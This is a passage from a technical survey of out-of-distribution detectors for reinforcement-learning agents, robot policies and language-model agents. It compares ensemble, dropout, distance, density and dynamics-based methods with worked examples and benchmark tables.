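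The energy score's advantage also depends on the metric. Liu and colleagues set a threshold at which 5% of CIFAR-10 images raised a false alarm. Averaged across six other image collections, the maximum probability then missed 51% of unfamiliar images and the energy score missed 33%. The energy score's average AUROC was only slightly higher than the maximum probability's (0.919 versus 0.909), and on images of textures it was lower (0.852 versus 0.885). Further training on a large set of example outliers cut the missed share to 3.3%, but developers must collect those images in advance, and the unfamiliar inputs an agent meets later may not resemble them.

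An agent that chooses from a fixed list of actions often computes logits too, so it can use the same scores with actions in place of classes. But a low top probability may mean only that two actions are equally good. Language models also use softmax to choose each token of text, which raises further problems.

### Disagreement between predictors

Many reinforcement-learning agents choose actions by estimating a Q-value, written Q(s, a). This is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, usually with later rewards counting for less. It is not a probability, so softmax scores do not directly apply to it, as Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out. An agent can instead keep N estimates of the same Q-value and use their variance as the OOD score:

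σ²(s, a) = (1/N) Σ_i (Q_i(s, a) − Q̄(s, a))²

Here Q̄ is the average of the estimates. Suppose five networks estimate the value of an action as 7.8, 7.9, 8.0, 8.1 and 8.2. The average is 8.0, the squared differences from it add up to 0.10, and the variance is 0.02. In another state, the same networks estimate 3, 5, 6, 9 and 12. The average is 7, the squared differences add up to 50, and the variance is 10. The averages are similar, so an agent that used only the averages would treat both actions as about equally good.

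Training pushes the networks to agree where there is data. Elsewhere, their estimates may differ because they depend partly on random choices made before and during training. Four methods produce this disagreement in different ways.

A **deep ensemble** is a set of separate networks trained on the same task. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend five networks. Each starts from its own random weights and sees all the training data in its own random order. Bagging, a standard technique that trains each network on a random resample of the data, made the results worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks usually benefit from more data.

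Each network in this method predicts a variance σ_i² as well as a mean μ_i. The variance of the combined prediction is

total variance = average of the σ_i² + variance of the μ_i

As in the entropy formula, the first term counts as aleatoric uncertainty and the second, the networks' disagreement, as epistemic. Suppose that in the first state above, each network also predicts a variance of 10 because the reward depends on a dice roll, while in the second state each predicts a variance of 0.02. The total is 10.02 in both states, so only the disagreement, which is 0.02 in the first state and 10 in the second, shows that the second is unfamiliar.

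**Bootstrap heads** need less computation than separate networks because they share most of one network. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) added ten output branches, or heads, to a standard game-playing agent called a deep Q-network (DQN) to help it explore better. A random mask can decide which heads learn from which experiences. Each head learns to match a target equal to the reward just received plus its own estimate of future rewards, so uncertainty about a later state can spread to earlier ones. Training ran about 20% slower than for an ordinary DQN. However, sharing layers makes the heads less diverse. If the shared layers of a coffee robot's network discarded information about the vase, none of the ten heads could detect it.

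**Randomised prior functions** address a different weakness. If an agent has never received a reward, every member of its ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in states the agent has never visited, and their agreement could be mistaken for knowledge. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) therefore gave each member a second network with fixed random weights and added its output to that of the trained network to produce the member's prediction.

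For example, suppose the correct value in a familiar state is 8, and two members' fixed networks output 3 and −2 there. Their trainable networks learn to output 5 and 10, so both sums are 8. In a new state, the fixed networks might output 6 and −4. If the trainable networks still gave 5 and 10, the sums would be 11 and 6, and the members would disagree. This disagreement isn't guaranteed, because the trainable networks could happen to offset the fixed ones in the new state too. For simple linear models with bell-shaped noise, though, the method gives exactly the uncertainty that follows from probability theory.

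**Monte Carlo dropout** gets several predictions from one network. Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them, and developers normally turn it off afterward. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, left it on, passed the same input through the network many times, and used the variance of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. The method needs no retraining if the network already uses dropout. In one test, networks trained on a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide made predictions far beyond the training data. Both the ordinary network and the version with repeated passes gave absurd values, but only the second reported high uncertainty.

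Critics of dropout object that its variance is not guaranteed to fall as evidence accumulates. Osband and colleagues proved in 2018 that duplicating the whole training set leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, so an agent cannot use it to tell whether it has seen something once or a thousand times. They acknowledge that the example is somewhat contrived, and real training data seldom consists of exact copies. In Kendall and Gal's depth experiment, which used dropout, epistemic uncertainty did fall as new images were added.

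### UBOOD

In a 2019 study, Sedlmeier and colleagues tested whether these estimates could detect unfamiliar states in reinforcement learning. They used a grid of 12 by 4 squares with a wall between its two halves. In training, the agent started on the left and had to reach a goal on the right. It lost 1 point for each step and gained 100 for reaching the goal. For the test, they swapped the start and goal sides, which produced states the agent had never encountered. They compared ordinary dropout, concrete dropout (which learns how often to switch off units), bootstrap heads, and bootstrap heads with priors.

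Over 10,000 training episodes, the bootstrap heads' uncertainty fell in the training layout and stayed higher in the swapped one. Adding priors widened the gap. Neither kind of dropout consistently gave higher uncertainty in the swapped layout. Dropout's uncertainty was sometimes higher there early in training, but later it was lower, so an alarm based on it could have rated the unfamiliar layout as safer than the training one.

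In the follow-up, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a complete detector called UBOOD. It relies on an earlier result that epistemic uncertainty is roughly inversely proportional to the density of training data. UBOOD works as follows:

1. Train the agent with one of the uncertainty estimators.
2. Calculate the uncertainty of the Q-value for every state and action in the training data.
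3. Set the threshold at the mean of these uncertainties plus one standard deviation.
4. In operation, flag any state and chosen action whose uncertainty exceeds the threshold.

If the training uncertainties had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the threshold would be 0.7. The rule needs no examples of unfamiliar states, and the threshold adjusts as training continues. But if the uncertainties followed a bell curve, about 16% of familiar inputs would raise an alarm, which could be far too many for a supervisor to review. The researchers present the rule as a first workable solution, and there are other ways to choose a threshold.

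They tested UBOOD in two environments that they could change gradually, and trained the agent only on the original configuration of each. In the grid, each new configuration moved the range of starting positions one column to the right and the range of goals one column to the left, until the two had swapped sides. The second environment was LunarLander, a simulation in which the agent lands a rocket on a pad. The pad was always in the upper left in the original configuration, and each new configuration moved it further towards the lower right.

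The study measured success with the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

| Estimator | F1 on the grid | F1 on LunarLander |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap heads, with or without priors | 0.674 to 0.958 | up to 0.903 |
| Concrete dropout | 0.020 to 0.738 | 0.280 to 0.484 |

The lowest bootstrap score, 0.674, is not impressive, since a detector that flagged everything would score 0.667 if half of the inputs were OOD. The lowest score came from the mildest change to the grid, in which 16 of the 25 possible pairs of starting column and goal column could also have occurred in training. The study counted all states from the new configuration as OOD, which lowered the detector's score for not flagging some states that were probably familiar. The highest grid score came from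 the fifth configuration, which shared no starting columns with training.

The uncertainty of the bootstrap heads rose as the agent's performance fell. This may be the most useful finding for a supervisor, because a warning based on that uncertainty carried some information about failure as well as unfamiliarity. With concrete dropout, however, uncertainty dropped sharply between the second and third configurations of the grid even though the agent earned less reward.

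The failure of concrete dropout surprised the researchers, who had expected its adjustable rates to avoid the problem with ordinary dropout. Increasing the number of passes from 40 to 80 helped only somewhat. They cite a possible explanation from earlier work on image classification, which is that each dropout prediction uses less of the network's capacity and the predictions are less diverse than an ensemble's. In the UBOOD experiments, the bootstrap estimates for familiar and unfamiliar states moved apart during training, while the dropout estimates did not. This is consistent with the explanation but does not test it directly. Both environments were small and deterministic, so the detector never had to distinguish an unfamiliar state from an unpredictable one.

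### A wider benchmark

*Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) extended the comparison to three standard tasks. In cartpole, an agent moves a cart to balance a pole, and in pendulum it swings a pole upright. In both, the researchers changed physical properties such as gravity and pole length. In the video game Pong, they added noise or blur to the images. They looked for versions on which the trained agent failed and tested the detectors on those. Besides ensembles and dropout, they tried DropConnect, which switches off random connections instead of units. The table gives each method's best AUROC on any version of a task.

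| Task | Dropout | DropConnect | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 0.780 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| Pendulum | 0.727 | 0.726 | 0.619 |
| Pong | not tested | 0.828 | 0.910 |

The researchers concluded that ensembles worked best overall, since they detected OOD inputs best on cartpole and Pong and their results varied least between trials. The evidence is more mixed than the evidence for UBOOD. Ensembles did worst on pendulum, and these comparisons use best results, which can make an erratic method look better than it is. When the cartpole's pole was four times its usual length, ensembles and DropConnect had almost the same average AUROC over five trials, 0.883 and 0.880. On Pong, ensembles were far better at detecting motion blur but slightly worse with moderate noise. Pendulum used a different learning algorithm from the other two tasks, so either the task or the algorithm could explain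 the poor results there.

### Ensembles in work from 2025 and 2026

Recent research still relies heavily on ensembles, but often for purposes other than raising an alarm. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a group of Q-value estimates to define a set of plausible values and trains the agent to act well across that set. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) combines an ensemble with distributional reinforcement learning, in which each member predicts the range of possible rewards instead of the average. Disagreement between members gives the epistemic uncertainty, and the spread of their averaged prediction gives the aleatoric uncertainty. An agent in an unpredictable environment needs to separate the two, which was not necessary in the UBOOD experiments.

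*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha et al., 2025) uses disagreement among several critics, networks that estimate Q-values, to decide whether a robot is ready to leave simulation. The researchers train the critics on ordinary simulated data. They also train each critic to make inconsistent estimates on data from a simulation with altered physics, such as a different mass, to make the critics disagree near the limits of their training data. They then measure the critics' variance on a small set of recordings from the real environment. They widen the range of simulated physics and continue training until this variance falls below a threshold, and only then deploy the robot. They report reliable OOD detection on simulated tasks and a four-legged robot.

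Their theoretical argument is less convincing than their experiments. They prove that changed dynamics alter the correct Q-values, and infer that the critics' variance will reveal the change. But critics trained only on dry roads may all give the same outdated value to braking on a slippery one, because the state looks the same before the car brakes. An ensemble of Q-values can detect changed dynamics only once they lead to states that look unusual. That can happen quickly, as in the cartpole benchmark, where the ensemble's disagreement exceeded the threshold from the first steps with the longer pole.

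Adding priors does not guarantee useful disagreement either. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) found that with the standard way of learning Q-values, uncertainty was nearly the same in states the agent visited often and states it did not know. The trainable network has to offset the fixed prior twice, once in its current estimate and once in the target it is learning to match. A modified method that handles the prior and the reward separately improved OOD detection, provided the priors varied smoothly enough. Both methods still predicted values poorly in parts of the sparsely visited regions, so the modification makes errors easier to anticipate but does not remove them.

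A score can also change during an episode for reasons unrelated to unfamiliarity. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the errors of a learned model of the environment typically grow later in an episode, particularly near its end or when a robot touches something. Suppose the score rises from 1 to 3 in a normal episode, and from 1 to 3.2 in one where a sensor fails halfway. Comparing the scores before and after the failure would suggest a clear detection, although the failure added only 0.2. Comparing the two episodes at the same moment removes the normal rise. Q-value uncertainty may have a similar problem. In the pendulum benchmark, dropout's uncertainty exceeded the threshold in the middle of an ordinary episode.

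### Cost, retraining and typical failures

The methods differ most in when a developer must choose them. A developer can add single-prediction scores to a finished network, and can also add Monte Carlo dropout if the network was trained with dropout. Bootstrap heads and priors must be in place before training. The number of predictions is small. For example, *Beyond Penalization* (2026) uses five networks for its ensemble baseline and 20 passes for its dropout baseline.

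| Method | Computing cost | Retraining | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability, entropy | One pass | None | High confidence on unfamiliar inputs; low confidence when familiar classes are similar |
| Maximum logit, energy | One pass | None | Unfamiliar inputs that produce large logits |
| Deep ensemble | About five times the training and five passes | Several networks from the start | All members make the same wrong prediction |
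| Bootstrap heads | About 20% slower training with ten heads | Needed to add the heads | Shared layers discard the unfamiliar feature |
| Heads or ensemble with priors | As above, plus the fixed networks | Needed to add the priors | Learning fails to separate familiar from unfamiliar states |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Often 10 to 80 passes, which can run in parallel | None if the network already uses dropout | Variance does not fall on familiar inputs, or is lower on unfamiliar ones |

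A developer cannot compare the scores directly, because an energy of −2 and a variance of 10 are in different units. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, describes the same problem with uncertainty measures in general, since some methods report mutual information and others report variance. Each score needs its own threshold, and to compare the methods fairly, a developer has to test them all on the same familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

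For an agent still in training, the reinforcement-learning results favour bootstrap heads or a small ensemble over dropout. But more predictors help only if they disagree about what matters. If five copies of the key-collecting agent had all learned that every key is valuable, they would agree about the surplus keys, and their low variance would give the supervisor no reason to step in.

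## Measuring unfamiliarity from distance, density and predicted dynamics

Several copies of an agent can agree in a state that looks nothing like their training data. A detector can catch such cases by comparing the input with the training data, without using the agent's confidence. The theorems on asking for help assume that an agent can measure exactly how far an input is from its training data. In practice, a developer has to decide which features to compare and how much weight to give each one.

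### Distance from familiar inputs

The Mahalanobis distance weights each feature by how much it varied in training:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the average training input and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how closely they vary together. Suppose an agent observes two unrelated features with averages of 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both one unit from the average in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1/1 = 1 and 1/0.1 = 10. The point (0, 1) is much less familiar because the second feature was almost never that far from its average in training.

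The covariance matrix also reveals unusual combinations of ordinary readings. Suppose a car's speed and engine noise, each rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, have a correlation of 0.9. A fast, loud car at (1, 1) has a distance of about 1.0, while a fast, quiet car at (1, −1) has a distance of about 4.5, although neither reading is unusual alone.

The method works poorly when the training data forms separate clusters. If a robot split its training time equally between two benches 10 metres apart, its average position is the empty floor halfway between them, where the Mahalanobis distance is zero. Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this problem by measuring how far an input is from the closest training example, or from the k-th closest so that one stray example matters less. On the empty floor, the nearest example is 5 metres away. However, the detector has to store and search the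 training examples.

Neither distance works well on raw images, where a small movement of the camera changes thousands of pixel values. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues explain in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022) that detectors therefore often measure distance or likelihood in a learned feature space. Such a detector cannot detect a vase that the features don't represent.

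*Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff et al., 2018) introduced Deep SVDD, which learns a feature space specifically for detection. The method trains a network φ to map familiar inputs close to a fixed point c, and its OOD score is the squared distance from that point, ‖φ(x) − c‖². The network could satisfy this objective perfectly by mapping every input to c, which would make the score useless. Ruff and colleagues showed that certain design choices, such as including bias terms, allow this collapse, and they ruled those choices out. A milder version of the problem remains, because training favours features that barely vary among familiar inputs, and those features may not change for unfamiliar inputs either.

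### Density and reconstruction

A density model estimates how common each kind of input was in training. The usual OOD score is −log p(x), which is high where the estimated density p(x) is low. Kernel density estimation places a small bump on every training example and adds the bumps together. It can represent both of the robot's benches, but it degrades as the number of features grows, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) points out. A normalizing flow is a neural network that converts complicated data into a simple bell-shaped distribution through reversible steps, which lets it compute a density for each input. *RC-NF* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to monitor whether a robot's state and the movement of objects still fit the task.

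An autoencoder can score unfamiliarity without estimating a density. It compresses an input x into a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from that code. Its OOD score is the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², where x̂ is the rebuilt input. The method assumes that a network trained only on familiar inputs will rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. However, a powerful autoencoder can rebuild some unfamiliar inputs well. For example, one that has learned to reproduce edges and colours in general may reproduce a new object made of ordinary edges and colours.

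Density models can also fail by giving unfamiliar inputs higher likelihoods than familiar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) trained several types of generative model on CIFAR-10 and found that the models gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. An alarm for low likelihood would have treated the house numbers as the more familiar images.

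This can happen even when the density model is exactly right. Suppose familiar inputs have 100 independent features, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The log density of an input is a constant minus half the sum of its squared features. For familiar inputs that sum averages 100, so their log density is about 50 below the peak. Suppose unfamiliar inputs have the same averages but standard deviations of only 0.5. Their sum averages 25, so their log density is only about 12.5 below the peak. A typical unfamiliar input therefore has about 2 × 10¹⁶ times the density of a typical familiar one, although almost no familiar input lies so close to the centre.

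Density is highest at the centre, but few familiar inputs fall there because the centre occupies very little of a space with 100 dimensions. Most lie in a large surrounding region, called the typical set, where the density at each point is lower. Nalisnick and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the house numbers, whose pixel values have roughly the same average as those of CIFAR-10 but vary less. The Mahalanobis distance has the same weakness, since it also treats the average as the most familiar point. A detector could flag unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones, but it would still miss an unfamiliar input with a typical density.

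### When the world stops responding as predicted

Each of these scores is computed from a single input, but an agent also sees what happens after it acts. When a car brakes on ice, its speeds and positions may all be familiar, and only the effect of braking has changed.

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, built a detector for such changes. The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, or PEDM, works as follows:

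1. Run the trained agent in its normal environment for 50 episodes and record every state, action and next state.
2. Train five networks on different random resamples of 90% of this data. Given a state and an action, each network predicts a mean and a variance for every feature of the next state.
3. In operation, draw 200 possible next states from each network, which gives 1,000 guesses.
4. Let the agent act, and compute the mean squared difference between each guess and the actual next state.
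5. Use the smallest difference as the OOD score, so that one accurate guess is enough to make a transition count as familiar.

Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second brakes, and the networks' guesses for its speed one step later range from 7.8 to 8.2. On a dry road the actual speed is 8.1, which will be very close to one of the guesses, so the score is almost zero. On ice the actual speed is 9.7. The closest guess is off by 1.5, so the score is 1.5², or 2.25. The guesses are equally spread out in both cases, so an alarm based on their disagreement would not detect the ice.

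The experiments support this reasoning. The researchers trained agents on four simulated tasks: Cartpole, running with a two-legged body (HalfCheetah), pushing an object with a robot arm (Pusher) and reaching for a target (Reacher). At a random moment in each test episode, they changed the mass of the body, applied an outside force, scaled the agent's actions, offset them or added noise to them. The table gives the average AUROC for severe versions of these disturbances.

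| Detector | Cartpole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density from a single bell curve | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Nearest neighbours, states only | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Nearest neighbours, states and actions | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| PEDM | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| RIQN, an earlier detector based on prediction error | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

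When Haider and colleagues used the variance of the same predictions as the score, the AUROC was only 0.49 on Cartpole and 0.48 on Reacher. They suspect that the networks often make similar, overconfident mistakes in anomalous states. Scoring each transition by its predicted density worked better than variance but worse than the distance-based score, with an AUROC of 0.84 compared with 0.93 on HalfCheetah. They attribute this to the same gap between density and typicality that affects image models. With many features, small prediction errors can make even a familiar transition look extremely improbable.

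Nearest-neighbour distance was competitive in every environment except Cartpole, where the agent coped so well with the disturbances that it stayed in familiar states. Each Cartpole episode also begins with a short phase in which the cart settles into position. This phase makes up little of the training data, so density-based detectors scored it as more unfamiliar than the disturbed phase that followed, and some did worse than chance. PEDM detected the disturbances easily, but they reduced the agent's reward by only 2%, so a supervisor would have received accurate warnings about changes that had little effect on performance.

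PEDM performed near chance at detecting minor disturbances, which typically altered a value by 1%, with average AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.58. The researchers consider these misses acceptable because the disturbances reduced the agents' rewards by no more than 1%. PEDM also detected slow sensor drift poorly in some environments, including Cartpole, where its AUROC was 0.57. It detected random sensor noise much better, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in all seven environments tested. Another limitation is that PEDM's warnings come only after the agent has acted.

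### Changes that appear only over several steps

PEDM judges each step separately, so it can miss a change in which every step looks ordinary, such as the small but persistent errors from a smudged lens. Nasvytis and colleagues designed tests for this case. They generated noise in which each value depends on an earlier one:

Y_t = φ Y_{t−1} + ε_t

Here ε_t is fresh random noise and φ sets how much of the previous value carries over. With φ at 0.95, a large error tends to stay large for many steps. A second version of the noise carried values over from two steps earlier instead of one.

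The agents trained with uncorrelated noise, so noise itself was familiar. At a random moment in each test episode, the noise became correlated while its magnitude stayed the same. In one group of tests, the researchers added the noise to the agent's observations. In another, they added it to the simulation's state, which changes the dynamics. They also ran a baseline test in which the agent observed only noise.

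Their own detector, DEXTER, treats recent observations as a time series. It divides the training data into windows of ten steps and calculates many statistics for each feature in each window, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. It then fits an isolation forest to each feature's statistics. An isolation forest repeatedly splits data at random cut-off points, and unusual examples tend to be isolated after fewer splits. In operation, DEXTER scores the latest ten steps for each feature and averages the scores.

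| Test | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only, one-step correlation | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| Cartpole, strong observation noise, one-step correlation | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Reacher, strong observation noise, one-step correlation | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Reacher, strong observation noise, two-step correlation | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Reacher, strong state noise, one-step correlation | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Cartpole, minor outside force | 0.59 | 0.72 |
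| Cartpole, severe outside force | 1.00 | 0.56 |

DEXTER had the higher AUROC in 30 of the 32 tests with correlated noise, but in some of those 30 its score was close to chance. PEDM was usually far better at detecting severe changes to the dynamics. The researchers had expected this, since DEXTER needs several steps of data before its statistics change.

They also gave both detectors a memory. A standard statistical method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up how far the OOD scores exceed their normal average:

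S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + A_t − Ā)

A_t is the current score and Ā is its average on familiar data. If the average is 0.5 and the score rises to 0.6 and stays there, no single step stands out, but the sum of the differences reaches 5 after 50 steps. With strong one-step noise added to Cartpole's observations, DEXTER with this running sum raised an alarm after about 15 steps on average, while PEDM took about 199. Under a severe external force, PEDM needed about one step and DEXTER took the full 200. Nasvytis and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two approaches.

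DEXTER's 794 statistics per window may be unnecessary. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with two statistics, the average value and a measure of how similar the latest value is to the others in the window. The resulting detector matched or beat DEXTER in 7 of 12 tests with observation noise and beat it in 10 of 12 with state noise. Training took about 2 seconds instead of 20 minutes. The detector needs two extra settings, one of which the researchers tuned on 100 additional episodes. It also shares DEXTER's weakness. Its AUROC for a severe outside force on Reacher was 0.65, compared with 0.98 for PEDM.

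### Which shifts each family can register

Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on one agent trained in the LunarLander simulation. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal episodes, then tested them on 20 episodes for each of nine kinds of fault. They compared each faulty episode with a normal one at the same time steps to control for any normal rise in the scores. The table gives the average AUROC over the nine faults for six of the detectors. Its last two columns also draw on how the methods work and on the other experiments in this section.

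| Detector | Average AUROC | Can register | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | Changed effects of actions | Slow sensor drift; noise correlated over time |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | Changed patterns across several steps | Sudden changes, until they fill enough of the window |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | Readings that were rare in training | Changed dynamics that lead to familiar states |
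| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | Transitions with little training data | Wrong predictions that all members share |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | Inputs it cannot rebuild | New combinations of familiar parts |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | Readings far from the training average | Gaps between clusters; familiar states at the wrong time |

The averages hide large differences between faults. The best detectors for sensor noise and for readings shuffled in time each reached 0.999. Delayed observations were harder to detect because an old reading still looks normal. A density model cannot detect the delay unless it also compares the reading with earlier states or actions. The hardest dynamics fault to detect appeared only when the agent fired its main engine. The researchers present the experiment as a demonstration of their framework, and results from one agent in one environment cannot establish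 which detector is best in general.

In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) try to detect both unfamiliar states and changed dynamics. They argue that uncertainty about values misses changes in the environment, while earlier dynamics models miss states that the agent rarely visited. They train several autoencoders to rebuild the next state given the previous one, and flag a transition when the error is high compared with errors on a calibration set. They report detection up to 17% better than earlier methods and a statistical guarantee that depends on how they set the threshold.

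All of these detectors would probably miss the key-collecting agent's surplus keys, because picking up a key still has the same effect as in training. A developer who thought to include the ratio of keys to chests among the compared features could also have varied it in training.

### Detectors for robot policies

Many recent robots learn by imitating human demonstrations, and their policies use camera images to plan a short sequence of actions, called an action chunk. These policies can often handle some novelty, so a detector that reports everything new will raise many needless alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a detector meant to separate harmless novelty from approaching failure.

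FIPER measures novelty with random network distillation. A fixed network with random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network is trained on successful runs to copy those numbers. The copy is usually less accurate on unfamiliar observations, so the difference between the two outputs serves as the OOD score. FIPER also samples many action chunks for the same observation and measures their entropy. Variance would be misleading because a robot that can sensibly start with any of three blocks will produce very different plans, while entropy stays fairly low as long as each plan clearly belongs to one of a few options.

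FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores stay high over a short period. Across three simulated and two real tasks, its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successful runs it left unflagged) was 0.78, compared with 0.69 for the best earlier method and 0.67 for FIPER's novelty score alone. With one type of threshold, FIPER caught 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successful runs. When either score could trigger the alarm, with the same type of threshold, it caught every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs.

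A detector can also reduce needless alarms by monitoring only the part of the scene that matters for the next movement. *PATCH* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) predicts how the camera image should change along the path the arm is about to take, discounts changes caused by the arm itself, and pauses the robot if an unexplained change persists. In tests on 400 short recordings of two real tasks, a detector based on overall image novelty caught most lasting obstructions but also reacted to clutter outside the arm's path and to hands that passed briefly through the scene. PATCH kept a high detection rate with fewer of these false alarms.

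Some robots already have a world model, a network that predicts future observations, and its prediction errors can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Dreaming the Unseen* (2026) compares a robot's predicted observations with its real ones to detect when someone moves the target object mid-task. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) tracks errors in both predicted observations and predicted rewards. It assumes that the policy is unreliable wherever the world model errs, because both learned from the same data. This is plausible, but a world model may mispredict a background that the policy ignores.

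Vision-language-action models take camera images, the robot's own state and a written instruction, and output action chunks. They are large, so sampling dozens of chunks at every step, as FIPER does, can be too slow. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces two scores that need little extra computation.

Their novelty score is based on the Mahalanobis distance of the features just before the model's last layer. These models build an action chunk by gradually refining random noise, so the features can vary even for the same image. The researchers remove this variation by always using the same noise sample when they compute the score. They calculate a separate average and covariance matrix for each position in the chunk, since predicting a distant action may require different features from predicting the next one. The score is the largest squared distance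 across all positions.

The other score measures whether the robot keeps changing its plan. Suppose a model plans ten actions, carries out five and then plans again. The last five actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first five of the new one. The score is the average difference between these two sets of actions, divided by a measure of how fast the robot is moving, because a 1 cm difference matters more during a slow, precise movement. The researchers smooth the score over time, since a single change of plan can be harmless. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold.

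The tests covered two models, π0.5 with 3.6 billion parameters and X-VLA with 0.9 billion, on six real tasks with roughly 80 runs each and on a large simulated benchmark, LIBERO-Plus. The metric was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct as the detection rate rises. A perfect detector scores 1, but the score for guessing depends on how common failures are, which is not the case for AUROC. STAC, the main comparison method, samples 32 chunks and compares successive plans.

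| Test | Novelty score | Plan consistency | VLA-FAIL | STAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus average, X-VLA | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| LIBERO-Plus average, π0.5 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Real block task, π0.5 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Real T-stacking task, π0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Plan consistency alone was often more accurate than the novelty score, and on the block task adding the novelty score made the result worse. The novelty score tended to give earlier warnings and did better when a robot retried the same movement endlessly or fell back on a default action, since both behaviours can be perfectly consistent. The combination added about 3 milliseconds to X-VLA's 136 and about 1 to π0.5's 77, so it can run while the robot works. It requires the model's fine-tuning data, which a company that licenses a finished model may not have.

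FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its scores are high. Most failures in its tasks showed up in both the observations and the actions, so this rule removed many false alarms. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either score is high, because some failures in its tasks showed up mainly in one score. Seligmann and colleagues still expect VLA-FAIL to miss cases where a robot confidently stops or ignores its written instruction, because the features and plans can both look normal. They suggest adding a model that can judge from the images and the instruction whether the robot is doing what it was asked.

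## Uncertainty estimates in language-model agents

A robot's developer can compare a new camera image with the robot's training images. Developers can rarely do the same for a language-model agent, which is a language model that acts by using tools such as a search engine, a payment system or a code interpreter. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* that companies often keep their training data private, and that even a public collection would be so large that summarising it would be impractical. A small sample could easily misrepresent such diverse data.

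"Training" is also ambiguous for these models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests. A task can be new to post-training but not to pretraining. For example, an agent asked to reset a hospital's drug cabinet may have seen the cabinet's manual in pretraining but nothing like the task in post-training. It might then know the right commands without having learned to check first whether a nurse is using the cabinet.

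Plaut and others therefore use uncertainty as a proxy for unfamiliarity. Most of the experiments test whether a model is less certain when it is wrong, rather than when an input is unfamiliar, so AUROC in this section usually means the chance that a random correct answer receives more confidence than a random wrong one. A supervisor may care more about errors than about unfamiliarity. But a model can get familiar questions wrong, and an uncertainty estimate that works on exam questions may not rise when operating conditions change.

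Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty is also harder. The entropy formula measures epistemic uncertainty as disagreement among the models that fit the training data, but a company normally deploys only one. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that with a single model the disagreement term is zero, so all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric even when the model lacks a fact. The difference matters because an agent should ask the user about an ambiguous request but search for a missing fact.

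### Token probabilities

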